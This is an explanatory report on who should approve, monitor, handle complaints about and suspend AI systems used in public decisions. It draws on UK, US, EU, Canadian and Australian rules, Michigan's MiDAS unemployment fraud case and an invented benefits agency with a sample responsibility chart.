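# Assigning responsibility for AI-driven decisions before deployment: who approves, monitors, handles complaints and suspends

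## What an AI-driven decision is and who takes part in it

Public agencies and private companies use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a job and who may enter a country. Several organisations usually share the work behind each decision. One company trains a model, another sells a product built on it, an agency buys the product, and an official signs the decision letter. Assigning responsibility before deployment means settling, before the system handles its first real case, which named people are responsible for approving its launch, monitoring it, handling complaints and suspending it.

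An *AI-driven decision* is a decision about a person that is made by an AI system, or that rests largely on the system's output even if a human signs it. The *vendor* is the company that supplies the system, and it may itself depend on other suppliers. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and is called the *agency* when it is a public body. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about.

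### Why a human signature is not enough

The words "even if a human signs it" matter because deployers seldom describe their software as making decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports that most employers thought their recruitment tools merely supported decisions, though the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one of its case studies, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green and shows the hiring manager the applicant's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. A manager can therefore decide some applications for a job while the tool's score decides others.

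UK law attaches special safeguards to automated decision-making. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), defines this as making decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful if someone can really influence the outcome before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

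The US federal government uses a different threshold. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to federal agencies, AI is *high-impact*, with or without human oversight, when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) applies this definition to hiring. Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what in fact justifies the decision. If an official reads the applicant's documents, checks them against the requirement and would reach the same result without the AI summary, the output is generally not a principal basis. If officials approve the output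 without reading the record, it is. Kupor otherwise urges agencies to adopt AI faster, so this strictness can't be attributed to hostility to the technology. Compliance is hard to prove, however, because a file can record an independent judgement that never took place.

In the EU, a company can make an automated decision about a loan without ever handling the application. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes this score to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

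Canada's federal rules have the broadest scope. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they apply to a system that contributes to an administrative decision at any point, even if it only shows a score or a summary to an officer who then decides. They cover software that recommends approving or denying a benefit application, but not software that checks whether an applicant has filled in every field or applies a clear statutory age limit. This scope is broader than the definition of an AI-driven decision above, because an officer may receive a summary and hardly use it. The four governments' rules differ on how much human thought takes a system out of the category, but a signature alone is not enough under any of them.

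### The people and organisations involved

The *model developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, trains the general-purpose model on which the product is built. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 such developers, searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations connected with them, including chip makers, cloud companies and data-labelling firms. The developer controls the training data, the model and the timing of new versions. It knows its own test results but little about the benefits office that uses the model. After a public consultation, the US telecommunications and information agency NTIA likewise wrote in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers have privileged knowledge of the model, while its actual effects depend on where and how somebody deploys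 it.

The vendor turns a model into a product for a particular task, such as screening renewals, and often runs it on servers it chooses. It controls the product's design and updates, but may know less about the underlying model than a customer would suppose. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people from vendors and public bodies and read 39 factsheets that vendors had filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public bodies, mostly state and local governments. They found that vendors who build on another company's model often had no access to information about its training data or internals, and so could not have disclosed it.

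An *integrator* connects the product to the agency's databases and case-management software. This may be a consultancy, the vendor or the agency's own IT department. The integrator controls which data reach the model and how its output is used, for instance by setting the score below which a case is refused. The integrator also decides what the logs contain. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, note that companies often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not the model version, instructions or thresholds that produced a given result. If the product uses a language model, each organisation in the supply chain can add its own standing instructions (system prompts), and according to *Position is Power* (2025) each can see only the ones it added.

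The next participant is the *agency buyer*, in practice a handful of procurement, IT and privacy staff. Most public bodies in the United States buy their AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, and five of those cities could not build their own systems. The buyer chooses the product and controls the contract terms, but must follow the same purchasing rules that cities apply to pencils and school buses. Staff can often acquire free or cheap AI without going through those rules, because the checks apply only above a cost threshold.

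Buyers mostly see what the vendor chooses to disclose. Of the 39 factsheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without a number. However, the Executive Office of the President tells agencies that lack access to a high-impact system's code, model or data to test it from outside, either by sending it queries and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

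The *programme manager* is the official who runs the benefit scheme from day to day. The manager sees totals, such as refusals, backlogs and appeals, but rarely sees the model itself. The manager also decides which cases go through the system, how many staff check its output and how long they have for each file. These decisions largely determine whether human review is meaningful. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped hiring managers from relying too much on scores when they had many applications.

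A *front-line worker*, such as a caseworker or a hiring manager, sees one file at a time, along with the system's output and perhaps a reason for it. The worker takes the final step in the decision, but this is a formality unless they have enough time and authority to control the outcome. A caseworker who spots a mistake in one file cannot see the hundred other files that may contain it.

The affected person sees the result and controls little beyond the information in the application and the choice to contest the decision. OQ, as the court calls her, asked SCHUFA for an explanation after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU observed that a lender generally does not have the information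 SCHUFA withheld, so asking the lender would not have helped her either.

The *regulator* is not part of the arrangement. It is the only one on this list that can demand documents from all the others and order them to make changes, but it usually gets involved late. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her request in June 2020, she appealed, and the European court answered the German court's questions in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint.

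A risk that arises only from the way different suppliers' components interact may be unknown to everyone involved because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, it may not appear until the customer uses the system.

### Responsible, accountable and liable

"Responsible", "accountable" and "liable" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech, and specialists distinguish them in different ways. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* calls responsibility, accountability and liability "closely related yet different", while *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as a part of accountability. Keeping the three separate is more useful. Being *responsible* means having the job of doing something, being *accountable* means having to explain and answer for the outcome, and being *liable* means owing compensation in law.

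Suppose an analyst at a benefits agency has to check a sample of decisions every Friday but skips three weeks, during which the system refuses people who qualify. The analyst is responsible for the check. The head of the programme is accountable, and must explain to the minister why nobody noticed. If a court awards the claimants compensation, the agency is liable. Liability cannot replace accountability, because the agency could pay every claimant without anybody explaining what went wrong.

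The account of accountability most often used in this field comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In 2007 he described accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adopts this account because it requires a designer to specify to whom someone answers, against what standards and with what consequences. A statement such as "the agency is accountable for the system" leaves out all three.

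### Four roles over the life of a system

Accountability for an AI system requires a person who can be questioned about it. Questions about approval, monitoring, complaints and suspension come up often enough that each of these four areas needs its own person.

The *approver* accepts the remaining risk and allows the system to go live. A *risk acceptance* is the approver's signed statement that the known remaining risks are tolerable for a stated use. The *monitoring owner* must track the live system's performance and report when it crosses a set limit. The *complaints owner* must get individual errors corrected and report patterns among them. A named person holds *suspension authority*, the power to restrict or stop the system without first getting anyone else's consent. The agency also needs a *fallback*, another way of making decisions while the system is stopped.

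The US federal rules for high-impact AI provide a basis for all four functions. The Executive Office of the President requires agencies to complete an impact assessment signed by the individual who accepts the risk, keep monitoring the system, offer human review and appeal where appropriate, and stop using a system that does not comply with the minimum practices. Only the risk acceptance requires an individual's signature. Each agency's Chief AI Officer must set up monitoring processes, but the agency decides who monitors a given system, who handles complaints about it and who stops it.

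Standard descriptions of the AI life cycle do not map neatly onto a buyer's work. A draft framework from the US standards institute NIST, which the NTIA cites, has seven stages, beginning with planning, data collection and training. For a bought system much of that is over before the agency sees a demonstration, and the list has no stage for retirement. From the agency's side the sequence looks more like this:

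| Stage | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The agency picks a product and agrees the contract | The buyer, with the future role-holders saying what information they will need |
| Testing | Staff try the system on realistic cases | The approver receives the results; the monitoring owner proposes limits |
| Approval | Someone accepts the remaining risk in writing | The approver |
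| Live use | The system handles real cases | The monitoring owner and the complaints owner |
| Update | The vendor or the agency changes the system or its use | The monitoring owner checks the effect; the approver decides again if the change is significant |
| Suspension | The agency restricts or stops the system and turns to the fallback | The holder of suspension authority |
| Retirement | The agency stops using the system for good | The complaints owner, because people may still contest past decisions |

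### An invented agency

The benefits agency in this example and its figures are made up. The agency uses a model that the vendor hosts to decide 1,000 benefit renewals every working day, or 5,000 a week. At first, 2% of all decisions are wrongful refusals, meaning that a person who qualifies loses the benefit. That is 20 people a day, or 100 a week. Later the vendor updates the model and the share rises to 5%, which is 50 people a day, or 250 a week.

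| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per week | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that are wrongful refusals | 2% | 5% |
| Wrongful refusals per working day | 20 | 50 |
| Wrongful refusals per week | 100 | 250 |

The agency has kept the same staff and rules, and it gets the same kind of applicants. The update is the realistic part of the example, since vendors do update or replace hosted models, and Jankov and Piernot warn that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. The federal memo defines a *significant modification* as a change that alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become misleading. An extra 150 wrongful refusals a week would surely qualify. But the definition depends on the change's effect, which the agency will not know until someone checks a fresh sample of decisions or enough of the people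 refused complain.

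## How responsibility is lost between agencies and vendors

After the model update in the invented agency, 150 more people a week wrongly lose their benefits. The vendor can say it only improved its model and the agency decides whom to refuse. The programme manager can say the agency's rules have not changed, and the caseworkers can say they followed them. All of this may be true, but nobody is required to answer questions from the people refused. Such gaps arise in several ways, often without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

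### Many contributors, none of them decisive

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson used the term *problem of many hands* for the difficulty, even in principle, of saying who is morally responsible for the outcome of a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them. Holding the most senior official responsible for everything ignores what the others did, while blaming the whole organisation lets each member escape responsibility. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had done and could have known.

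Responsibility is hard to assign when several causes work together. Suppose wrongful refusals result from the combination of a cut-off score that is slightly too strict, wage records that are a month old, and caseworkers who have four minutes for each file. The integrator, the records office and the programme manager can each say that their part was harmless by itself. But most of the mistakes would not have happened if any one of those parts had been different, so each of the three caused the harm.

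The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) updates her argument for machine learning and lists many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers may treat "bugs" as unavoidable and so as nobody's fault, that people may blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that licence terms may let a company own software without being liable for it.

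When public bodies buy AI, many people are involved at several levels, as Hickok (2022) explains in *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems*. National, state and city governments each have their own budgets and priorities, several companies build and maintain each product, and the product has layers that few people understand. Confusion at one level makes it harder to trace a fault at another.

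### Knowledge and control in different organisations

Even when everyone's contribution is clear, the person who could correct a fault may not know about it. In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described *algorithmic supply chains*, in which several organisations linked by flows of data jointly produce one system's output. Each organisation can see only part of the chain, and Cobbe and her colleagues call the limit of what it can see the *accountability horizon*. An agency usually knows who its vendor is but may know nothing about the company that trained the vendor's model.

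In the invented agency's case, only the vendor knows about the update and only the agency sees the refusals. If 13 weeks pass before someone connects the update to the refusals, the extra errors will have affected 1,950 people. Both organisations can plead ignorance, which counts as an excuse in most accounts of moral responsibility. The excuse is weaker if they could have arranged beforehand to share this information.

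Purchasing rules sometimes add to an agency's ignorance of the system it buys. Hickok points out that the main US federal purchasing regulation excludes source code, algorithms and flow charts from the "form, fit, function" data that describe a purchased product. An agency that wants more has to negotiate for it in the contract.

### Policy choices hidden in software settings

A statute may penalise a claimant who *intentionally* gives false information, but a computer needs a rule to identify such claimants. Someone has to decide what the system does when a claimant does not reply or two records disagree. If a benefits office made that choice in a circular to its staff, lawyers would probably read it and a legislator might ask about it. In a software project, the same choice can look like a technical requirement. The programmers regard it as the agency's policy, while the agency's policy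 staff regard it as a software detail.

Hickok warns that vendors tend to reduce public policy to whatever they can quantify and code. An agency may do the same when it writes the requirements. Either can then change who loses a benefit without anyone recording that the policy has changed.

### Citing the system as cover

An organisation can also use a system to avoid questions that it ought to answer. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this *agency laundering*, after money laundering. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing the colleagues who teach it. The head knowingly appoints a committee whose members already want to abolish it, then says that the committee decided.

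Their definition of laundering has five conditions. An organisation is morally responsible for some matter, gives another person or process a causal role in it, and presents that person or process as neutral, relevant or reliable. This obscures how much of the outcome it caused, and so the organisation fails to account for what happened. The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation that otherwise looks the same. For example, a department head who appoints a committee out of a sincere belief in democratic government has to explain that choice, but is not hiding another decision.

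According to Rubel and colleagues, Houston's school district met all five conditions. It dismissed teachers partly because of their scores from EVAAS, a system it defended as a reliable measure of students' progress. Students' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, so the district gave the dismissed teachers a faulty explanation. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took more care with a risk score used in criminal sentencing. It required judges to support their sentences with factors independent of the score, so that they could not explain a sentence by pointing to the software.

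### Michigan's fraud system, 2013 to 2015

All of these mechanisms operated in Michigan. After the 2008 recession, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013.

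In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software followed fixed "logic trees" and did not learn. When an employer's records disagreed with a claimant's reports, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. It had no way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. If the claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly lied. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional.

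If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for repayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The agency then took unpaid sums from tax refunds and wages. It billed one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account nearly a year after her benefits ended.

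The agency created many of the discrepancies itself by averaging wages. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Spreading the $6,500 over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, which makes eight honest reports look false. (Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.)

#### How many accusations were wrong

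Press reports often give a single error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) cited it alongside the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud. But the Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed only 22,427 of those cases and that the rate applied to cases the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) later covered cases with some staff involvement. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the final totals.

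| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | About 20,900 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, as of May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 44,000 | About 70% |

The agency says it wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). That is compatible with 44,000 reversed cases, because one person could have several. The 93% figure comes from the state's review, not a court finding, and is one of the plaintiffs' allegations in the lawsuit against the vendors.

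The agency had not assigned cases to staff at random, and staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, so the difference in error rates does not prove that human involvement halved the errors. The records of human involvement are also doubtful. A witness for the agency testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another claimant. But her file had the word "batch", which marked automatic processing, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A reversal also does not always mean that the claimant's report was correct. Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong wages, but said that she had not meant to.

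#### What the agency and its contractors said

The agency wrote the rules, and its technology director, Clayton Tierney, testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. FAST Enterprises, which configured the software, therefore argued that it had merely followed the agency's directions in good faith. It also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could be sued for violating someone's rights. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), the district court answered by quoting an earlier appeals court decision: "MiDAS did not create itself." FAST had also agreed to make the letter templates comply with legal requirements for delivery. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees had helped write the letters.

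CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised the agency and managed the project. Its chief executive said that CSG had no power to set policy or choose the logic trees. CSG had recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions, but the agency did not adopt the recommendation. CSG had also recommended averaging wages when neither employer nor claimant supplied credible figures, and had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. The agency relied on CSG's expertise for the tender document, which called for software that could decide cases "without staff intervention". When the agency reviewed the cases with staff involvement, wage averaging figured in 72% of the reversals.

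The agency divided the work among its own staff in much the same way. A team drafted the forms, its manager Susan Easton revised them, and the legal department reviewed them before they went to the policy director, Stephen Geskey, and then to the head of the agency. Easton could not recall whether anyone had discussed due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. Geskey said he had not personally reviewed whether certain forms were lawful. He also said he had advised against the logic trees for fraud, but the court could not establish which of two successive agency heads had received the advice. Debra Singleton, who ran collections, knew nothing of the alleged error rate and had no power to stop collecting. When claimants phoned her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call another number.

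Sharon Moffett-Massey became head of the agency in April 2014, six months after MiDAS launched. Her name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by", and she could approve changes to the system. She testified that she knew of no "issues" beyond "a hiccup here or there". Yet around August 2015, after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic fraud findings switched off. A month later, she was still telling the US Department of Labor that federal rules did not restrict such findings. In November, the department formally concluded that the automatic findings had violated those rules.

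In public, officials often blamed the technology. A *TIME* article quoted by the University of Michigan reported that they tended to cite the "unknowable nature" of the algorithms, although anyone with access to the logic trees could have read them. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) quotes a later head of the agency as saying that the case had shown "the limitations of our existing computer system". This only partly fits agency laundering, because the agency's witnesses openly testified that it controlled the rules. In court, FAST was the party that tried to use the software as a defence.

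#### How the lawsuits ended

Grant Bauserman brought a class action against Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which had told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time. The state's hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 and declared its own findings void that September. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people in his position could sue the state for damages under its constitution.

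The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr puts the number of recipients at about 3,000 of the 40,000. The number is small because the settlement covered only people whom the agency had forced to pay, or whose refunds it had taken, without a hearing. The court had also ruled in 2019 that claimants must act within six months of losing the money, which excluded one of the three original plaintiffs. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), from the Michigan news service MIRS, reports that the judge who approved the settlement congratulated the lawyers on full compensation for those they could represent "given the limitations".

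Cahoo and others sued three contractors and 19 agency employees in federal court. SAS, a software company and one of the three contractors, was no longer a defendant by the end of 2020. In 2021 the district court refused to dismiss the claims against FAST and CSG, holding that a party can be a cause even if others also contributed. It dismissed Singleton and two other managers but kept Moffett-Massey and Geskey in the case. The federal appeals court released those two in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw. By then only four plaintiffs remained. The agency had sent each of them notices before it took any money, although Mendyk's went to an address where she no longer lived. The court found no clearly established law that made such notices inadequate.

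In January 2024 the plaintiffs settled with the contractors and dropped the suit (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). No jury decided how much of the harm the vendors had caused. The state paid compensation, but more than eight years after the shutdown no court had held any individual or vendor liable.

### The argument that this is a failure of design

One can respond to such cases by looking for the guilty party, or by treating the confusion itself as a defect and holding the people who set up the arrangement responsible for it. The argument for the second response is that the gaps are foreseeable, an agency can close them before launch, closing them later costs more, and some parties gain from leaving them open.

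The general danger was foreseeable, since Nissenbaum had described it 17 years before MiDAS went live. Some of the specific faults were foreseeable too. CSG had recommended human review, state law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, and a claimant who has moved will not answer a letter sent to the old address. But foreseeing a fault is easier for outsiders than for the people who built the system. Tierney and Geskey looked into a complaint that the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that the agency did not.

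Before launch, an agency can settle who must approve a rule, who checks its effects and who may stop it, but it cannot resolve every question about causes, particularly when a fault arises from an unexpected interaction between suppliers' products. The Michigan case also shows that naming a responsible official is not enough. Moffett-Massey had both a formal role and the power to change the system, yet the automatic findings continued for about 16 months under her. She lacked a measured error rate, which the state worked out only after the shutdown.

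The cost figures are consistent with the premise but do not prove it. Michigan refunded $20.8 million after its review and paid another $20 million in the settlement. The total of $40.8 million is close to the system's $47 million price, as reported in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Not all of that total is a cost of delay, since the refunds returned money that the state should never have taken. The cost of an early check is a better comparison. If 93% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would on average have contained 18 or 19 errors. Reviewing 20 files costs little, provided that reviewers look at the evidence instead of just following the same logic trees. For a system with a rare or subtle fault, an adequate sample could be far larger, and agencies must also pay for checks on the many systems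 that turn out to work.

Theory supports the remaining premise, that some parties gain. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats organisations that make algorithmic decisions as agents of the public whose interests may differ from the public's. Because secrecy lets them hide errors that suit them, the paper proposes that a lopsided pattern of errors should trigger a duty to disclose more. In Michigan the errors brought in money. MIRS reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

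That is evidence of a benefit, but not of a plan. The state's review examined only people whom the agency had accused, so it could not show how much fraud the system missed or whether its errors really were lopsided. Steve Gray, who exposed the scandal as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, went further, telling Bridge Michigan that the state's low rate of benefit recipients was "baked into the system". However, Michigan had also restricted eligibility by law two years before MiDAS, so it is difficult to say how much the software contributed. The design argument does not depend on a plan, because staff have little reason to spend time and money clarifying responsibility if leaving it unclear does the organisation no harm.

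### Gaps that a chart of duties may not close

Some philosophers think that learning systems raise a problem that better organisation cannot solve. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that such systems change their own rules while they operate, so nobody has enough control over their behaviour to be responsible for it. One of his examples is a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. It seems unfair to blame the manufacturer if it could not have predicted the movement, and the robot cannot be blamed either. Matthias called the result a *responsibility gap*.

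The MiDAS case cannot refute Matthias's argument about learning machines, because MiDAS followed fixed rules. But it shows that people can lose track of responsibility even when a system is entirely predictable, so anyone who blames machine learning needs evidence that learning was the cause. Rubel and colleagues add that Matthias concentrates on the moment of injury. The manufacturer in his example also decides to sell the toy, and it can explain how thoroughly it tested the toy around small children. A company that responds to questions about those choices by citing a responsibility gap may be laundering its agency. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine gaps exist.

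In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps. People may be unable to find anyone who deserves blame, to get an explanation from the individuals involved, to hold public bodies to account, or to make designers and users aware of their duties beforehand. They recommended designing both the technology and the institutions around it so that people keep meaningful control. A chart of duties can help people get explanations and know their duties in advance. It cannot make someone blameworthy for an event that no reasonable person could have prevented, and it may do harm if it is used to blame people who had no control.

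Several organisations can share responsibility for a decision while one named person has to explain what happened. Rubel and colleagues hold that a company's responsibility for a complex platform is spread across its employees, contractors and others, and cannot be reduced to any one developer's. Holding only one person responsible could let everyone else avoid blame, which would have been a mistake in Michigan, where the agency's rules, CSG's advice and FAST's software all contributed. An agency head can still be obliged to answer a claimant's question promptly, even if a court later divides the damages among three organisations.

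## Naming the people who answer, and whether it works

Project managers use a *responsibility chart* to show who has to explain a wrongful refusal and who may switch off the software. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom but rarely includes this information.

### A chart for the benefits agency

The usual format is a RACI table, named for the four roles people can have in a task, which are responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Consulted people give advice before the task, and informed people hear about it afterwards. Each row covers one task and should contain a single accountable person, however many others do the work.

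The benefits agency and the people in its chart are fictional. The chart needs a row for each of the four roles the agency must fill before launch.

| Task | Accountable | Deputy | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the launch and any significant change | Ruth Adler, director of benefits | Tom Okafor, deputy director | The project team, which runs the tests and writes up the known risks | Lawyers, the vendor and the other three role-holders | Caseworkers |
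| Monitor the live system | Priya Nair, head of quality | Owen Hughes, senior analyst | Two analysts, who recheck a sample of decisions every week | The programme manager and the vendor | Adler and Bello |
| Handle complaints | Daniel Weiss, head of appeals | Mei Tan, appeals manager | Appeals caseworkers | Lawyers | Nair, every week |
| Restrict or stop the system | Grace Bello, chief operating officer | Ivan Petrov, duty manager | IT staff, who disconnect the model, and caseworkers, who run the fallback | Nobody | Adler, Nair, Weiss, the vendor and claimants whose cases are delayed |

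Standard RACI has no column for deputies. A deputy takes over the whole role while the holder is away, so there is always exactly one accountable person. After the vendor's update, the system wrongly refuses 30 more people a day. If Bello took a two-week holiday without Petrov as deputy, that could add up to 300 people over ten working days.

The agency has left the "Consulted" cell for suspension empty because a duty to consult a colleague can block the suspension if that colleague does not answer the phone.

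The programme manager is not accountable for any of the four tasks, because they have to clear 5,000 renewals a week, and a suspension or an embarrassing error rate would make that harder. If a small agency has nobody else to appoint, it could at least choose deputies from outside the programme.

The chart gives names as well as job titles because a chart with only titles can look complete while a post is vacant. Someone therefore has to update it whenever a named person leaves their role.

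### How to spot a bad chart

A common fault is to make two people accountable for one task. If Adler and the head of IT both approve the launch, each may assume that the other has read the test results. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) discusses how people who share a task feel less responsible for it, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. It also describes an earlier experiment on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without thinking. Two-person crews were just as prone to this bias as people working alone, so a second signature may add less protection than it appears to. The remedy is to divide the task into two rows, so that Adler answers for whether the agency should launch and the head of IT answers for whether the data feeds work.

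Naming a committee can hide the same fault. If the accountable column says "AI steering group", it is unclear who decides when members disagree or when something goes wrong three weeks before the next meeting. In those three weeks, the invented agency would have made 450 extra wrongful refusals. The committee can stay on the chart as an adviser, as long as its chair or another named person has to decide.

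Some charts list the vendor's account manager as the owner of monitoring or suspension. This person may know the product better than anyone at the agency, but has no authority over who receives benefits and answers to a company that wants the system to keep running. The account manager belongs among the people the agency consults or those who do the work.

The hardest fault to see on paper is that a well-chosen person lacks the information or time to do the job. Michigan's Sharon Moffett-Massey, for example, had the power to act but no measured error rate. If rechecking a file takes 15 minutes, a weekly sample of 100 takes 25 hours, which Nair could not fit around her other work without the two analysts.

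A rehearsal before launch exposes most of these problems. Nair can try to produce an error rate from a week of test cases, and Bello can try to switch off the test system on a Friday evening. If Bello has to ask the vendor for a password, the agency learns that she does not yet have the authority to suspend the system.

### What three government schemes require

Australia requires its federal agencies to name people at two levels. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each agency appoints one or more *accountable officials*, who answer for how the agency carries out the government's AI policy. Each use of AI that the policy covers also needs an *accountable use case owner*, who answers for assessing the system's impact, monitoring it regularly and revising the assessment when necessary.

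The agency records each owner's name and email address in a register, along with what the AI does, whether it is in operation, and how risky it is before and after safeguards. For high-risk uses, the register must also give the dates of the last and next reviews, so readers can see when a review is overdue. Agencies send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. They must also report each new high-risk use, though the report does not prevent them from going ahead.

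The standard allows agencies to split the accountable official's duties between several officials or give them to the chair of a committee. They may also divide a use case owner's accountability between roles, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends that they consider sharing it with their technology staff. Owners can delegate their tasks to other suitable staff, and ownership can change over the system's life.

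A good argument for this flexibility is that a benefits manager may be unable to tell whether a model has become less accurate, and an engineer may not know the eligibility rules. Splitting responsibility works if each question still has one person who must answer it. However, the register does not require a description of the split, so two officials could appear as joint owners of a system without having agreed which of them watches the error rate.

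Local governments in the United States can start from the Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*, a template that the GovAI Coalition developed, with blanks for the agency's name and job titles. In its hierarchy, each department's AI lead raises concerns with the chief AI officer. This officer makes sure that every request to buy AI is reviewed, and decides on each request together with the cybersecurity office. The chief information officer can send difficult cases to a committee of the city council.

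The ladder mainly concerns policy and purchasing. The impact assessment form has more useful questions for live operation. Before the purchase, the department that wants the system must state who will be accountable if it fails, who has the authority to stop or limit it, and how the service would continue without it. The agency then publishes the completed form, so a journalist or claimant can look up the answers. The form has two weaknesses: the question about failure uses "accountable" and "responsible" interchangeably, and a department could write just "the IT division".

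The US Defense Department's questionnaire, which Tradewind AI hosts, is the most detailed of the three. It covers who monitors the data, the model and possible misuse, who sorts reported incidents, who decides to return to an earlier version, and who decides to deactivate the system. Project teams must also consider who makes that last decision in a case their procedures don't cover.

One group of four questions closely matches the tests for a bad chart. Teams have to say whether a specific person or role controls changes to the system, whether that person has the authority to order corrections, whether they have full access to its inputs, outputs and performance figures, and whether the work could continue if someone else took over. But these questions concern changes during development, and the damage in the invented agency began with a change to a live system.

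| Role | Australian standard | GovAI Coalition handbook | Defense Department questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The use case owner assesses the impact; no named approver | The chief AI officer and the cybersecurity office, sometimes the city council | Who decides to retrain, upgrade or retire a model |
| Monitoring | The use case owner | The department using the system, which normally reports once a year | Who monitors data, models, misuse and harm |
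| Complaints | No separate role | How people can appeal an error, but not who handles the appeal | Who sorts concerns and incidents |
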